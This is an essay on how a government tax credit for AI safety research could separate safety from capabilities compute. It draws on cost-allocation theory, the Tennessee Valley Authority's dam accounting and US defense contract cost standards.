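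Outsiders may also know least about this kind of work. In a short May 2026 post, *Labs' unpublishable alignment science*, Tan guesses that AI companies have a body of research on making models behave as intended that they can never publish because it is too closely tied to their post-training secrets. Post-training is the training a company does after it has a base model, including training on human feedback. If Tan is right, companies would resist describing some of their most useful safety projects in a public report, and a credit that required published findings, like the one ARI proposes, would tend to exclude those projects.

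The sole-purpose test is fairly easy to check, because one other use of the results is enough to reject a claim. But it encourages waste. The company could run the hacking evaluation twice, once for each team, and claim the safety team's run. It would use another 2,000 GPU-hours to learn the same thing, and the government would pay part of the bill.

Under the main-purpose test, the company could share one evaluation between the teams and still count it as safety work. Good evidence of purpose is hard to find, though. The database names the team that owns each job, but the company decides which team that is. A plan written before the run would be better evidence, particularly if it says what the company will do with the result. If a bad score can delay a model's release, the evaluation has a safety purpose, even if the capabilities team also finds the score interesting. Human-feedback training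 would still be hard to classify, and its classification would decide whether all 10,000 GPU-hours count as safety work.

Splitting a job by percentage avoids having to class all of it as safety or capabilities, but the percentage can't be measured directly. Raising safety's share of the human-feedback job from 30 to 40 percent adds 1,000 GPU-hours to the claim, as much as the entire interpretability run. Two careful reviewers could easily differ by that much. An agency could find out how often they do by giving both the same jobs and comparing their answers.

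Unlike the other three tests, the any-benefit test depends on what a job leads to, which the company may not know when it files its claim. Researchers could run the interpretability job purely for safety, and a colleague could use the findings two years later to train a better model. The job would pass the sole-purpose test but fail this one. A tax authority is unlikely to reopen old returns every time this happens, so it would probably ask whether a benefit was likely when the job ran. The company's stated purpose would then again count as evidence.

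### Which mistake costs more

No test will sort every job correctly, so a regulator has to decide which mistakes to accept. Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition of capabilities work. Restricting that work should substantially slow AI progress. The restriction should still have that effect when companies adjust or redescribe their activities to escape the definition. And reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to class an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

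They point out that a very simple definition, classing everything an AI company does as capabilities, meets all three requirements. They propose a narrower one so that companies still have compute to improve safety and outsiders can keep using the models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. If the narrower definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work, the one for narrow product development, or both.

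If the goal is to slow AI progress, their preference for strictness is easy to defend. Suppose a company may use up to 20 percent of its compute for capabilities work, and reviewers wrongly class a safety job that uses 1 percent as capabilities. The company must drop the job or cut the same amount of other work that counts toward the cap, and neither choice speeds up AI progress. If reviewers instead class a capabilities job of that size as safety, actual capabilities work rises to 21 percent, and the company learns how to describe the next such job to get it approved.

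Strict classification has a drawback for safety even here. Once a safety job falls under the cap, it competes for compute with work that improves the company's products, and it may well lose.

For a subsidy, the harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim that a job is safety work depends on what the company would have done without the money. Suppose a job costs $100 million and the credit is 25 percent. If the company would have run the job anyway, accepting the claim wastes $25 million and rejecting it does no harm. If the company would run the job only with the credit, rejecting the claim loses any safety benefit the job would have produced.

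This argument supports a strict test for much dual-purpose work. Companies train on human feedback because customers want assistants that follow instructions, so most of that training would go ahead without any credit. An interpretability run with no planned product is more likely to need outside money.

But a strict test can fail to reward a company for doing dual-purpose work more safely. Suppose a company can train its next model by the usual method for $100 million, or by a safer method for $110 million. Both methods make the model more capable, so neither earns a credit under the any-benefit test. Neither earns one under the sole-purpose test either, so the company has no new reason to choose the safer method. If the safer method passes the main-purpose test, the government pays a credit of $27.5 million on its full cost, nearly three times the extra $10 million. A credit on the extra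 $10 million alone would cost $2.5 million, but that might not be enough to change the company's mind.

Paying only for the extra $10 million is the most sensible of these options, but the database doesn't contain that figure, because it records only the $110 million job that the company ran and not the $100 million job it decided against. The company would have to estimate the cost of the cheaper method, and would have a reason to underestimate it.

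Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This makes sense for a rule that limits compute. A subsidy would need to handle small jobs more carefully, because a safety project might spend $20,000 on chip time and pay two researchers for six months. A credit based only on the database would cover the chip time but not the salaries, which are nearly all of the cost.

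### What it is worth to know whether safety work advances capabilities

Gan's simulations give a rough idea of how much the overlap between safety and capabilities could matter. In them, a regulator fixes compute shares before learning which of 13 possible "technologies" describes how safety research works. Safety compute does nothing for capabilities in ten of these technologies, but in the other three it also advances capabilities, an effect Gan calls spillover.

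Gan measures the regulator's mistake as regret, meaning how much more likely a catastrophe is under the chosen shares than under the best shares for the technology that turns out to be real. The regulator picks the shares that minimize the largest possible regret. In the main case, regret is at most 0.15 percentage points for the ten technologies without spillover. The other three produce the worst case of 5.90 points, which falls to zero if the regulator knows in advance whether there is spillover.

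Spillover matters because it changes how much compute the regulator can assign to safety research. The regulator may not reduce service to customers by more than a set amount, which limits safety compute. If safety research also speeds up capabilities, better models reach customers sooner and make up for part of the lost service. A regulator who knew this would assign more compute to safety research. One who doesn't know has to choose shares that would stay within the limit even without spillover, and so assigns too little compute to safety.

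The result rests on strong assumptions:

- A single company starts with 50 percent of its compute in capabilities research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.
- At full speed it takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI along the way.
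- The regulator may cost customers at most 11.5 percent of the service they would have received in those 18 months, and may delay no stage of progress by more than 12 months.
- Once development is finished, all the compute from capabilities research can go to customers.
- The regulator can see how the company uses compute and can enforce the shares, and the company has no aims of its own.
- Learning whether there is spillover costs nothing, and the answer is always right.

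The timetable and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from data. If customers can't use the compute that capabilities research frees, the worst regret is 4.86 points. Gan also tried 12 other sets of parameters, and regret from spillover was between 7.2 and 10.7 points in all of them.

Gan also finds that knowing whether safety research is weakly productive doesn't change worst-case regret, which is the largest mistake across the 13 technologies. Spillover causes that mistake, so information about anything else can't reduce worst-case regret while the regulator remains unsure about spillover. Gan notes that the exercise doesn't measure the value of learning about safety productivity in general.

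Gan's regulator also has a simpler task than a tax authority would, because it needs only one fact about safety research as a whole, while a tax authority has to label thousands of separate jobs. The company in the model has no aims of its own, so it has no reason to mislabel anything, but a subsidy would give a real company one. The simulations support finding out how much safety research helps capabilities, perhaps by following a sample of projects for a few years. They provide little evidence about whether any of the four tests would work on a tax return.

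They do count against the any-benefit test as a rule for subsidies. When safety research has spillover, Gan's informed regulator buys more of it, because it costs customers less. Under the any-benefit test, this research would get no subsidy. A full subsidy isn't clearly right either, since a company can sell the improved capabilities and so already has some reason to fund the work. Dual-purpose research could instead earn a credit at a lower rate. Reviewers would then have to sort jobs into three groups, and a company could gain by moving a job across either of the two boundaries between them.

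## How can a shared cost be split, and is any split correct?

Even if reviewers labeled every computing job correctly, an AI company would still have costs that belong to no single job, such as the cost of training a shared base model. Economists, engineers and accountants have devised dozens of formulas for dividing them. A standard test can show that a division charges one activity too much or too little, but many divisions usually pass, and the cost figures alone don't make any of them correct.

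### Three totals for one company

An imaginary AI company would spend $10 billion a year if it did only capabilities work and $1.4 billion if it did only safety work. It does both for $10.4 billion, which is $1 billion less than the two would cost separately (10 + 1.4 − 10.4 = 1).

The simplest explanation for these totals is that either kind of work would need a $1 billion base model. On top of that, the company spends $9 billion only on capabilities and $0.4 billion only on safety. Safety work uses 6 percent of the company's GPU-hours and 15 percent of its staff.

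The incremental cost of each activity follows by subtraction:

- Safety: cost of both − cost of capabilities alone = 10.4 − 10 = $0.4 billion
- Capabilities: cost of both − cost of safety alone = 10.4 − 1.4 = $9 billion

If safety pays only its incremental cost of $0.4 billion, capabilities pays for the whole base model, but safety covers all of it if it pays its stand-alone cost of $1.4 billion. The other methods are meant to give a sensible figure between these two, though not all of them do.

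### Dividing by an allocation key

With an allocation key, each activity pays its percentage of the key times the cost pool. If the pool is the company's entire bill, safety pays:

- By GPU-hours: 0.06 × 10.4 = $0.624 billion
- By headcount: 0.15 × 10.4 = $1.56 billion

The company could also charge each activity its direct costs first and use the key only for the $1 billion base model. Safety would then pay 0.4 + 0.06 × 1 = $0.46 billion by GPU-hours, or 0.4 + 0.15 × 1 = $0.55 billion by headcount. Using the smaller pool lowers the headcount figure by about $1 billion, which is more than switching keys changes the result for either pool. A rule that specified the key but not the pool would therefore leave most of the result undetermined.

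Regulators of railroads and other utilities know the smaller-pool approach as fully distributed cost. Braeutigam (1979), in *An Analysis of Fully Distributed Cost Pricing in Regulated Industries*, writes it as a formula. Activity *i* pays Cᵢ + fᵢ × F, where Cᵢ is its direct cost, F is the shared cost, and the fractions fᵢ add up to 1. He studies three keys that regulators have used:

| Key | Formula for fᵢ | Safety's fraction | Safety pays |
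|---|---|---|---|
| Use or output | xᵢ / Σx | 6% of GPU-hours | $0.46 billion |
| Direct cost | Cᵢ / ΣC | 0.4 / 9.4 = 4.3% | $0.443 billion |
| Revenue | Rᵢ / ΣR | 0% | $0.4 billion |

Safety's share of revenue is zero because customers pay for products, not safety research. Safer products may well sell better, but the company's accounts would not show how much of the revenue came from the added safety.

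### The dams of the Tennessee Valley

Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1930s, when the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government corporation, began building dams that could each hold back floods, deepen the river for boats and generate electricity. The 1933 law that created the TVA required it to work out how much of the cost of its early projects to charge to flood control, navigation, fertilizer, national defense and power, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*.

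The TVA considered 13 methods, including equal charges for every purpose and plain judgment. It maintained that its allocation rested on judgment and not on any one formula. J. S. Ransmeier, who published a study of the TVA in 1942, was unimpressed by pure judgment and compared it to a "trance method", as Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, recounts. Ransmeier also found that the TVA had in fact used a formula and then rounded the results. It was a variant of a proposal by Martin Glaeser, an economics professor at the University of Wisconsin, and it worked like this:

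1. Add up the direct costs of each purpose, such as locks for navigation and turbines for power.
2. Estimate what a separate system would cost if it served only that purpose and served it equally well. If the benefits are worth less than this, use the value of the benefits.
3. Subtract the direct costs from that figure.
4. Divide the joint costs in proportion to the remainders.

By June 1945 the TVA had spent $563 million on 16 multipurpose projects, and $346 million of this was joint cost. To divide the joint cost, planners had to imagine a separate system of dams for each purpose, though nobody intended to build them. The navigation system had ten dams with locks, the flood control system had nine reservoirs that would stand empty between floods, and the power system had twelve hydroelectric plants. The remainders came to 30.2 percent for navigation, 29.5 percent for flood control and 40.3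 percent for power, which the TVA rounded to 30, 30 and 40.

Parker's *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943) defended such results as approximately correct, because even a large change in how the TVA divided the common costs had a much smaller effect on each purpose's share of the total. In the 1945 figures, an equal split of the common costs would have lowered power's share of the total only from 47 to 43 percent.

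This is less reassuring for AI safety, which is small compared with capabilities. Moving the entire cost of the base model from safety to capabilities raises the capabilities bill by 11 percent, from $9 billion to $10 billion, but cuts the safety bill by more than two thirds, from $1.4 billion to $0.4 billion.

### Separable costs and remaining benefits

Engineers later refined the TVA's formula into the "separable costs–remaining benefits" method, which became the standard textbook method for multipurpose reservoirs. A separable cost is the same thing as an incremental cost. Each purpose first pays its separable cost. The purposes then divide whatever is left in proportion to their remaining benefits:

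- Remaining benefit rᵢ = (benefit or stand-alone cost, whichever is lower) − separable cost
- Charge to *i* = separable cost of *i* + (total cost − sum of all separable costs) × rᵢ / Σr

For the AI company, suppose first that safety and capabilities work are each worth at least their stand-alone costs. The separable costs are $0.4 billion for safety and $9 billion for capabilities, which leaves 10.4 − 9.4 = $1 billion to divide. The remaining benefits are 1.4 − 0.4 = $1 billion for safety and 10 − 9 = $1 billion for capabilities, so each pays half of what is left. Safety pays 0.4 + 0.5 = $0.9 billion in total, and capabilities pays 9 + 0.5 = $9.5 billion.

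Suppose that the safety work is worth only $0.8 billion. Its remaining benefit falls to $0.4 billion, and it pays 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 / 1.4 = $0.69 billion. Someone would have to decide whose benefit counts, because safety work may be worth $0.8 billion to the company's shareholders and far more to everyone else. Avoiding a disaster also has no market price. But a rough estimate is enough here, because any value above $1.4 billion gives the same result.

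*Game theory and the Tennessee Valley Authority* (Heaney and Straffin, 1981) uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to give the engineers' formula another rationale. The formula minimizes the largest "propensity to disrupt", which is the amount the others would lose if one participant left, divided by the amount that participant would lose. Suppose safety pays $0.624 billion, the GPU-hours figure. If the two activities separated, safety would lose 1.4 − 0.624 = $0.776 billion and capabilities would lose 10 − 9.776 = $0.224 billion. By leaving, capabilities would therefore cause a loss about 3.5 times as large as its own. If safety pays $0.9 billion, each would lose $0.5 billion.

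### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another way to divide a joint cost or gain in 1953. Imagine that the activities join the company one at a time, and that each pays whatever it adds to the total when it arrives. The last to arrive usually gets the best deal, because the others have already paid for what everyone shares. To remove this advantage, the Shapley value averages each activity's payment over every possible order of arrival. With *n* activities, the formula is:

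xᵢ = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [c(S) − c(S without *i*)]

The sum runs over every group S that contains activity *i*. The number of activities in the group is *s*, and c(S) is what the group would cost by itself. The factorials give the fraction of all orders in which *i* arrives just after the rest of S. An AI company with two activities has only two orders:

| Order of arrival | Safety pays | Capabilities pays |
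|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, then safety | 10.4 − 10 = 0.4 | 10 |
| Safety, then capabilities | 1.4 | 10.4 − 1.4 = 9 |
| Average, in billions of dollars | 0.9 | 9.5 |

The Shapley value gives the same result as the remaining benefits method, but the match is weak evidence that $0.9 billion is right, because both formulas divide the savings from sharing equally when there are two activities. With more activities they can differ, though often not by much. Young reproduces TVA data for a system that costs $412.6 million. The remaining benefits method charges navigation $117.5 million, flood control $99.2 million and power $196.0 million, if each purpose is worth its stand-alone cost. The Shapley value charges them $117.8 million, $100.8 million and $194.0 million.

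Shapley proved that only one formula, now called the Shapley value, meets four requirements. The charges must add up to the total cost. Activities that affect costs in the same way must be charged the same amount. An activity that adds nothing to the cost of any group must be charged nothing. And dividing two kinds of cost separately, such as chips and salaries, must give each activity the same total charge as dividing them together. In *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, Shubik (1984) recalls suggesting in 1962 that a company could treat these requirements as accounting conventions and use them to assign costs to its divisions.

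A company would first have to decide what counts as one activity. If the imaginary company splits capabilities into two divisions that both need the base model, three activities share the $1 billion equally, and safety pays 0.4 + 0.33 = $0.73 billion. If it keeps capabilities whole and splits safety into two teams, those teams together pay 0.4 + 0.67 = $1.07 billion. The work and the total cost are the same in both cases. Young gives the similar example of a mathematician on a lecture tour, who could divide the airfare among the sponsors or among the lectures, and concludes that the right choice depends on the context.

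### Ramsey pricing

All the methods so far aim at a fair division. Ramsey pricing, which goes back to a 1927 article by Frank Ramsey, aims to cover shared costs while discouraging as few useful purchases as possible. It puts the largest markups on services whose buyers are least sensitive to price. If demand for one service doesn't depend on the price of another, the rule is:

(price − marginal cost) / price × price elasticity of demand = the same number for every service

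Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, and elasticity measures how strongly sales respond to price. If buyers of one service are four times as sensitive to price as buyers of another, the first service's markup, as a fraction of its price, should be a quarter as large as the second's.

Ramsey pricing might help an AI company set prices for chatbots and coding tools, but safety research has no price and no measured demand. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) notes that planners often lack the data Ramsey pricing needs even for water supply, where people pay bills.

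### Faulhaber's test

In 1975 the economist Gerald Faulhaber precisely defined cross-subsidy, in which one activity is charged for part of another's cost. A division without cross-subsidy charges no activity less than its incremental cost or more than its stand-alone cost. Young notes that Ransmeier had already proposed the upper limit for the TVA's dams.

For the AI company, safety must pay between $0.4 billion and $1.4 billion, and capabilities must pay between $9 billion and $10 billion:

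| Method | Safety pays | Capabilities pays | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost for safety | 0.4 | 10.0 | Yes, at the limit |
| Base model divided by GPU-hours | 0.46 | 9.94 | Yes |
| Whole bill divided by GPU-hours | 0.624 | 9.776 | Yes |
| Remaining benefits, or Shapley value | 0.9 | 9.5 | Yes |
| Stand-alone cost for safety | 1.4 | 9.0 | Yes, at the limit |
| Whole bill divided by headcount | 1.56 | 8.84 | No |

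Dividing the whole bill by headcount charges safety $0.16 billion more than its stand-alone cost and capabilities $0.16 billion less than its incremental cost. These two failures always occur together when the charges add up to the total, because one activity's overpayment equals the other's underpayment. Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, uses the stand-alone limit to identify the service that is the source of a cross-subsidy and the incremental limit to identify the service that receives it, according to its *Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia*.

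Towns that share a water system have reason to insist on the upper limit, since a town that pays more than its stand-alone cost would do better to leave. A safety team can't leave its company, and under a tax credit the company might welcome a high safety figure. It is the government that has reason to object, because if it recognizes $1.56 billion of safety costs, it accepts a higher price than an independent laboratory would need to do the same work. Young and colleagues treat the lower limit as a principle of fairness that holds even when cooperation is compulsory.

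Faulhaber (2005), in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services*, says people have often misunderstood and misapplied the test. With more than two services, it has to cover every group of services as well as each service on its own. Young and colleagues give an example from southern Sweden, where they combined 18 municipalities into six units that could share a water system for 83.82 million kronor. Under the remaining-benefits method, each unit would pay between its own incremental and stand-alone costs. But three neighboring units together would pay 29.80 million kronor, although they could supply themselves for 27.26 million. Under the Shapley value, these three would also overpay, by 0.43 million.

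The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of participants. The 18 municipalities could form 262,143 groups, which is why the researchers combined municipalities. An AI company with 20 research programs would have more than a million possible groups, and somebody would have to estimate the stand-alone cost of each group.

### Why the test leaves a range

The gap between the two limits equals the savings from sharing, which are $1 billion for both safety (1.4 − 0.4) and capabilities (10 − 9). In this example, that is the cost of the base model. The test therefore determines who pays the direct costs, on which there was little disagreement, but allows any split of the model's cost. The range widens as the shared model becomes more expensive.

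Usage records can settle how to split some shared costs. If a safety team runs twice as many experiments, the company needs more chip time and electricity, and it can tell from its records which team caused the increase. But the cost of training the base model doesn't depend on how much each team uses it. If the safety team doubles its use, the model still costs $1 billion. If either the safety or the capabilities team stops using the model, the company still has to train it for the other. The company saves the $1 billion only if both stop, so it can't use the records to work out what share of the training cost each team caused.

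The company could still divide the cost of the model by usage because that seems fair, much as housemates might divide an internet bill by hours online. That is a decision about fairness, and the usage records can't show that dividing by usage is better than dividing equally.

Knowing more about what safety researchers need would narrow the range. Suppose they could do all their work on a smaller model that costs $0.2 billion. Safety's stand-alone cost would fall to 0.4 + 0.2 = $0.6 billion, so the GPU-hours figure of $0.624 billion would fail the test. The Shapley value would fall from $0.9 billion to $0.5 billion.

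Airport runways are a similar case, because the largest aircraft determines how long and strong a runway has to be. Under the Shapley value, all aircraft share the cost of the runway that the smallest type needs, and only the aircraft that need each further extension share its cost. Young's figures for Birmingham airport in 1968–69 show that a Boeing 707 would have paid about 33 times as much per landing as a small Fokker Friendship. On the same principle, safety and capabilities would each pay half of the first $0.2 billion for the AI model, and capabilities would pay the other $0.8 billion.

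But some safety work needs the company's largest model, because its purpose is to find out whether that model is dangerous. The stand-alone cost of this work is hard to interpret, because a company that did no capabilities work would hardly train a powerful model just to check that it was safe. The TVA's hypothetical dams were more plausible, since somebody might have wanted a dam for flood control alone. One could reasonably count the safety testing as a cost of capabilities work, just as crash tests are a cost of making cars.

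### The case against any fixed rule

Braeutigam writes that any rule for assigning shared costs to individual services "will be arbitrary". He collects six criticisms of fully distributed cost, some of which apply to safety subsidies as well as utility prices.

No formula for splitting a shared cost is uniquely acceptable. In the 1950s the Illinois Commerce Commission declined to order an electric company to carry out a fully distributed cost study, because at least 29 rival formulas existed for capacity costs alone. A service whose revenue falls short of its fully distributed cost therefore isn't necessarily receiving a subsidy, since the shortfall might disappear under another formula.

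The method can also be circular. A railroad's revenue depends on its past prices, so a regulator who divides costs by revenue partly bases new prices on old ones. Dividing costs by GPU-hours at an AI company has a similar problem, because a safety team's use depends on how much compute managers give it. If managers turn down most of the team's requests, as OpenAI's leaders reportedly did with the Superalignment team, this method will assign little of the shared cost to safety.

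Keys can also raise one activity's charge when only another activity's costs have grown. Suppose the imaginary company spends another $1 billion on chips for capabilities work and hires nobody. Its total bill rises to $11.4 billion, and if it divides the bill by headcount, safety's part rises from $1.56 billion to $1.71 billion. The company has recorded another $150 million of safety spending without any change in its safety work. Safety's incremental cost, stand-alone cost and Shapley value stay the same. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only symmetric method that divides the full cost and never raises an activity's charge when that activity's contribution to costs stays the same or falls.

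More sophisticated formulas have their own defects. Young and colleagues found that if the Swedish water system went 4 million kronor over budget, one of the six units would pay 0.16 million less than before under the remaining-benefits method. Young also proved that with five or more participants, no method can both pass Faulhaber's test whenever that is possible and guarantee that a participant's charge never falls when the cost of a group it belongs to rises. Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, list six properties that participants might want and note that no method has all of them. They compare choosing a method to choosing a voting rule, where people have to decide which properties matter most to them.

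There is also a theorem about shared computers. Theodore Groves, in a chapter of Young's collection, considers a company that provides a common service, such as computing facilities, to divisions whose real needs its managers don't know. He shows that no method of charging out the full cost can both lead the divisions to report their needs truthfully and produce the right amount of the service. So even a company that sincerely wanted to divide its costs well couldn't find a formula that does everything. (Whether companies distort their figures when a government pays is a separate question, and there is evidence on it from other industries.)

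### The case for a rule that can be checked

Regulators and managers still divide shared costs. Young reports a 1981 survey in which 80 percent of companies charged some of their central management and service costs to their divisions. Braeutigam acknowledges that regulators see fully distributed cost as a practical way to handle a difficult problem. Regulators have to approve some figure, and an arbitrary one may be better than arguing over the split again every year.

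Auditors can also check a simple key by counting employees and comparing GPU-hours with the company's logs. They can't check the $1.4 billion estimate this way, because it depends on the costs of a safety-only company that doesn't exist. This matters a great deal to accountants, who can be legally liable for the accuracy of financial statements. The Shapley value needs the same hypothetical estimates, and a huge number of them when there are many activities.

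The Swedish municipalities chose a simple rule and divided costs by population. Under that rule, the unit that included the city of Malmö would have paid 34.22 million of the plan's 83.82 million kronor, though it could have supplied itself for 20.81 million. Young and colleagues still find the choice unsurprising, because everyone could agree on population figures, while future demand for water was uncertain. But as costs rose and towns found more water of their own, they began to question the use of population.

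Berg and Weisman take the opposite view in a study of telecommunications costs, arguing that a rough approximation of the right number is better than a precise calculation of the wrong one. They consider incremental cost the right benchmark for detecting cross-subsidy because it tracks what causes a cost. This is a strong argument when the question is how much safety work added to a company's spending. If the company would have trained the base model anyway, safety work added $0.4 billion, regardless of what the model cost. But incremental cost can't determine safety's fair share of the model's cost, because it assigns none of that cost to safety.

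A regulator can get some of the advantages of both approaches by charging direct costs first and using a simple key only for what remains. In the two-activity example, this always passes Faulhaber's test. Safety's charge is $0.4 billion plus some fraction of the $1 billion model, so it must fall between $0.4 billion and $1.4 billion. The fraction is still arbitrary, but everyone can see how much money depends on it. The guarantee holds only if the recorded direct costs match the incremental costs. If the company records $0.3 billion of capabilities experiments under safety by mistake, safety's direct cost rises to $0.7 billion, and a headcount key brings its charge to $0.85 billion. That charge is still within the permitted range, so only someone who examined the experiments would find the error.

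## How do US defense contract rules assign shared costs?

The US Defense Department buys from companies that make military and commercial products in the same plants, so it has to decide which of their costs to pay. Under its rules, contractors charge direct costs first and divide the rest using fairly simple formulas. Government auditors can then examine the costs the contractor recorded as direct.

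Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed amount, regardless of how the contractor keeps its books. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, it pays what the work actually costs, usually plus a fee, so the contractor's accounts largely determine the bill. The Defense Department uses cost-reimbursement contracts when nobody can predict the cost well, as with a new type of submarine.

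Newport News Shipbuilding, a Virginia shipyard, earned between 85 and 99 percent of its yearly revenue from the Navy in the mid-1990s, mostly under contracts whose price depended on the yard's costs, according to federal judge Ellis (2003) in *United States v. Newport News Shipbuilding, Inc*. Suppose a similar yard does 90 percent of its work for the Navy under such contracts and 10 percent for commercial buyers at fixed prices. The yard bears the full cost of $10 million of design work if it charges that work to a commercial ship, but the Navy pays $9 million if the yard treats the work as overhead and spreads it over everything it builds.

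Two sets of rules limit how defense contractors charge shared costs to the government. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's general purchasing code, sets out which costs the government will pay. The Cost Accounting Standards, in Part 9904 of the federal procurement regulations, govern how a contractor measures its costs and assigns them to contracts.

### Which costs belong to one contract

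Under the FAR, a contractor may assign a cost to a government contract if (1) it incurred the cost specifically for that contract, (2) the cost benefits both the contract and other work and can be divided in reasonable proportion to the benefits, or (3) the cost is necessary to run the business, even if nobody can tie it to a particular contract. At an AI lab with a shared cluster, a safety experiment's GPU-hours would qualify under the first condition, the base model under the second and the payroll department under the third. Maryland applies nearly the same test to state contracts, according to Trellis' *21.09.01.05. Allocable Costs*.

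Standard 402 prevents a contractor from charging for the same thing twice. The contractor must treat costs that serve the same purpose in similar circumstances as either all direct or all indirect. If a company charges one contract directly for its engineers' travel, it can't put similar travel for other contracts in an overhead pool that the first contract helps pay for.

In one of the standard's examples, a contractor has ten firefighters who protect the whole plant, and a new contract that uses flammable materials needs three more at a fixed post. The contractor may charge that contract for both the three and a share of the ten only if its written practices already treat the two groups as serving different purposes. Similarly, for an AI cluster, a company that charges its safety team's evaluations directly to safety would have to remove the capabilities team's evaluations from any pool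 that safety helps to pay for.

Large contractors file a Disclosure Statement that describes how they separate direct from indirect costs and how they divide each pool of indirect costs. Under standard 402, this statement essentially determines whether two costs serve the same purpose. A contractor may change its practices, but the law protects the government from paying more as a result. Under a similar rule, an AI company would choose its cost pools and the measures for dividing them before claiming a subsidy, and could not raise the claim by switching from GPU-hours to headcount the next year.

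The Defense Contract Audit Agency examines contractors' records, and a contracting officer can refuse to pay a cost. An equivalent auditor for an AI cluster would be able to trace the safety claim to the job database and read the code behind a sample of jobs.

These rules are better at keeping a company's cost allocation consistent than at making it accurate. A company can choose and disclose a practice that favors it from the start, then follow it for years. But it has to choose without knowing every future project, and it must apply the practice even when that loses it money.

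### How to divide the rest

Standard 418 requires a contractor to group indirect costs into "homogeneous" pools. A pool qualifies if its main activities relate to contracts in a similar way, or if dividing each activity's costs separately would give about the same result. In one of the standard's examples, a single pool for machining and assembly does not qualify.

Suppose machining overhead is $8 million and assembly overhead is $2 million, and one contract uses 10 percent of the machine time and 50 percent of the assembly labor. With separate pools, the contract's share is 0.1 × $8 million + 0.5 × $2 million = $1.8 million. If the contractor combines the pools and allocates the total by assembly labor, the share is $5 million. An AI company would similarly have to keep chip costs and office costs in separate pools.

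The contractor must then divide each pool by what causes the cost or who benefits from it. For most supporting services, the standard ranks the possible measures:

| Order of preference | Measure | Example from the standard | On a shared AI cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Resources used | Flight hours of a company aircraft | GPU-hours, adjusted for chip type |
| Second | Output | Floor space, weighted by type of building | Number of experiments, weighted by size |
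| Third | A proxy that varies with the service received | Value of materials issued | Number of researchers on each team |

A contractor can move down the list only if the better measure is unavailable or impractical, so an AI company that logs every computing job could hardly divide its chip costs by headcount. A different rule applies to cost pools that contain a lot of supervision. These are normally divided by labor hours or labor cost, or by machine-hours if they consist mainly of depreciation, maintenance and utilities.

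The contractor may set a rate in advance, such as $200 per flight hour, and revise it if the expected cost for the year changes, for example to $240 per hour. If the difference is significant, the contractor must also adjust earlier charges. A price per GPU-hour would need the same correction, since each hour of use costs more when a cluster is idle more than expected.

The standard also covers a service that two contracts use at once. In its example, one contract's manager is taking a company flight, and a second contract's manager learns of the trip and joins. The company must divide the cost of the flight between the two contracts, even though the second manager adds almost nothing to it.

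A base model resembles that flight, so under standard 418 safety work would be charged part of the cost of training it. But the standard requires only that this share be in "reasonable proportion" to benefit or cause, and doesn't specify how large it should be.

Standard 403 applies to a head office that serves several divisions. The company charges costs directly to divisions where it can, and then divides the cost of central services by use. For data processing, the regulation suggests measuring use by machine time or the number of reports. The remaining costs are mostly those of running the company as a whole, including the cost of the chief executive. If they are large relative to revenue, the company must charge each division a share equal to the average of three percentages: its share of payroll, its share of revenue, and its share of buildings, equipment and inventory.

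A company with $30 billion of revenue reaches that point when the remainder exceeds about $67 million. If an AI company's safety division had 15 percent of the payroll, no revenue and 6 percent of the equipment, it would bear (15 + 0 + 6) / 3 = 7 percent of the cost of the chief executive's office. The equipment percentage includes chips the company owns or holds under a finance lease, which resembles a purchase, but not ordinary rentals. A company could therefore change the result by renting more of its chips.

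Standard 410 covers general and administrative costs within a single business unit. The unit divides them among its contracts in proportion to each contract's other costs, but it must leave out purchased materials and subcontracts if including them would significantly distort the result. Suppose one contract costs $60 million, including $50 million for purchased parts, and another costs $40 million, including $10 million for parts. The first contract bears 60 percent of the general and administrative costs if the unit counts parts, and 10 / (10 + 30) = 25 percent if it leaves them out.

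At an AI company, rented compute would be the equivalent of purchased parts, and leaving it out of the allocation base would shift legal and recruiting costs toward teams with many people and few chips. The company would have trouble treating the cluster itself as a general administrative cost. In one of the standard's examples, a scientific computer used mainly for research may stay in the administrative pool only if no other base fits its cost better, and GPU-hours would be a better fit for a cluster.

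### How the government pays for research it did not order

Defense contractors also do research that no contract requires, which the regulations call independent research and development. The contractor chooses the projects. The government pays for part of this research through overhead, so the arrangement is somewhat like a tax credit for AI safety research.

Standard 420 makes the individual project the basic unit of account. It was meant to address problems that a government report had found with the definition of research tasks, the assignment of costs to research projects and the division of those costs among contracts, as GovCWiki's *Cost Accounting Standard 420* recounts. The money moves in four steps:

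1. The contractor opens a project and charges it for wages, materials and related overhead, but not for general administration.
2. It adds its projects together in a research pool. It may group very small projects, and it generally can't move a project's costs into another year.
3. It divides the pool among all its contracts, military and commercial, normally by the same measure it uses for general administration.
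4. The government pays the part that falls on its cost-reimbursement contracts.

If a company spends $50 million on independent research and its contracts cost $1 billion before administration and research, the company adds 5 percent to each contract's cost to cover the research. If $800 million of the work is for the government on cost-reimbursement terms, the government pays for $40 million of the research. The equivalent for an AI cluster would be a separate account for each safety project, covering its own GPU-hours and a share of power and repairs.

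Copying the whole arrangement would do little for AI safety because it reimburses a contractor's research costs in proportion to the government's share of its business. A shipyard that works almost entirely for the Navy recovers nearly all of its research costs, but a company that did 2 percent of its work for the government would recover only 2 cents of each dollar it spent on safety research.

The government used to limit this support more tightly. Until 1991, a project had to have a potential relationship to a military function. Since then it has only had to be of potential interest to the Defense Department. The qualifying aims Ellis lists include strengthening American industrial competitiveness and promoting technologies with both military and civilian uses. The department also negotiated annual dollar ceilings with its largest contractors until Congress phased them out in the first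 half of the 1990s.

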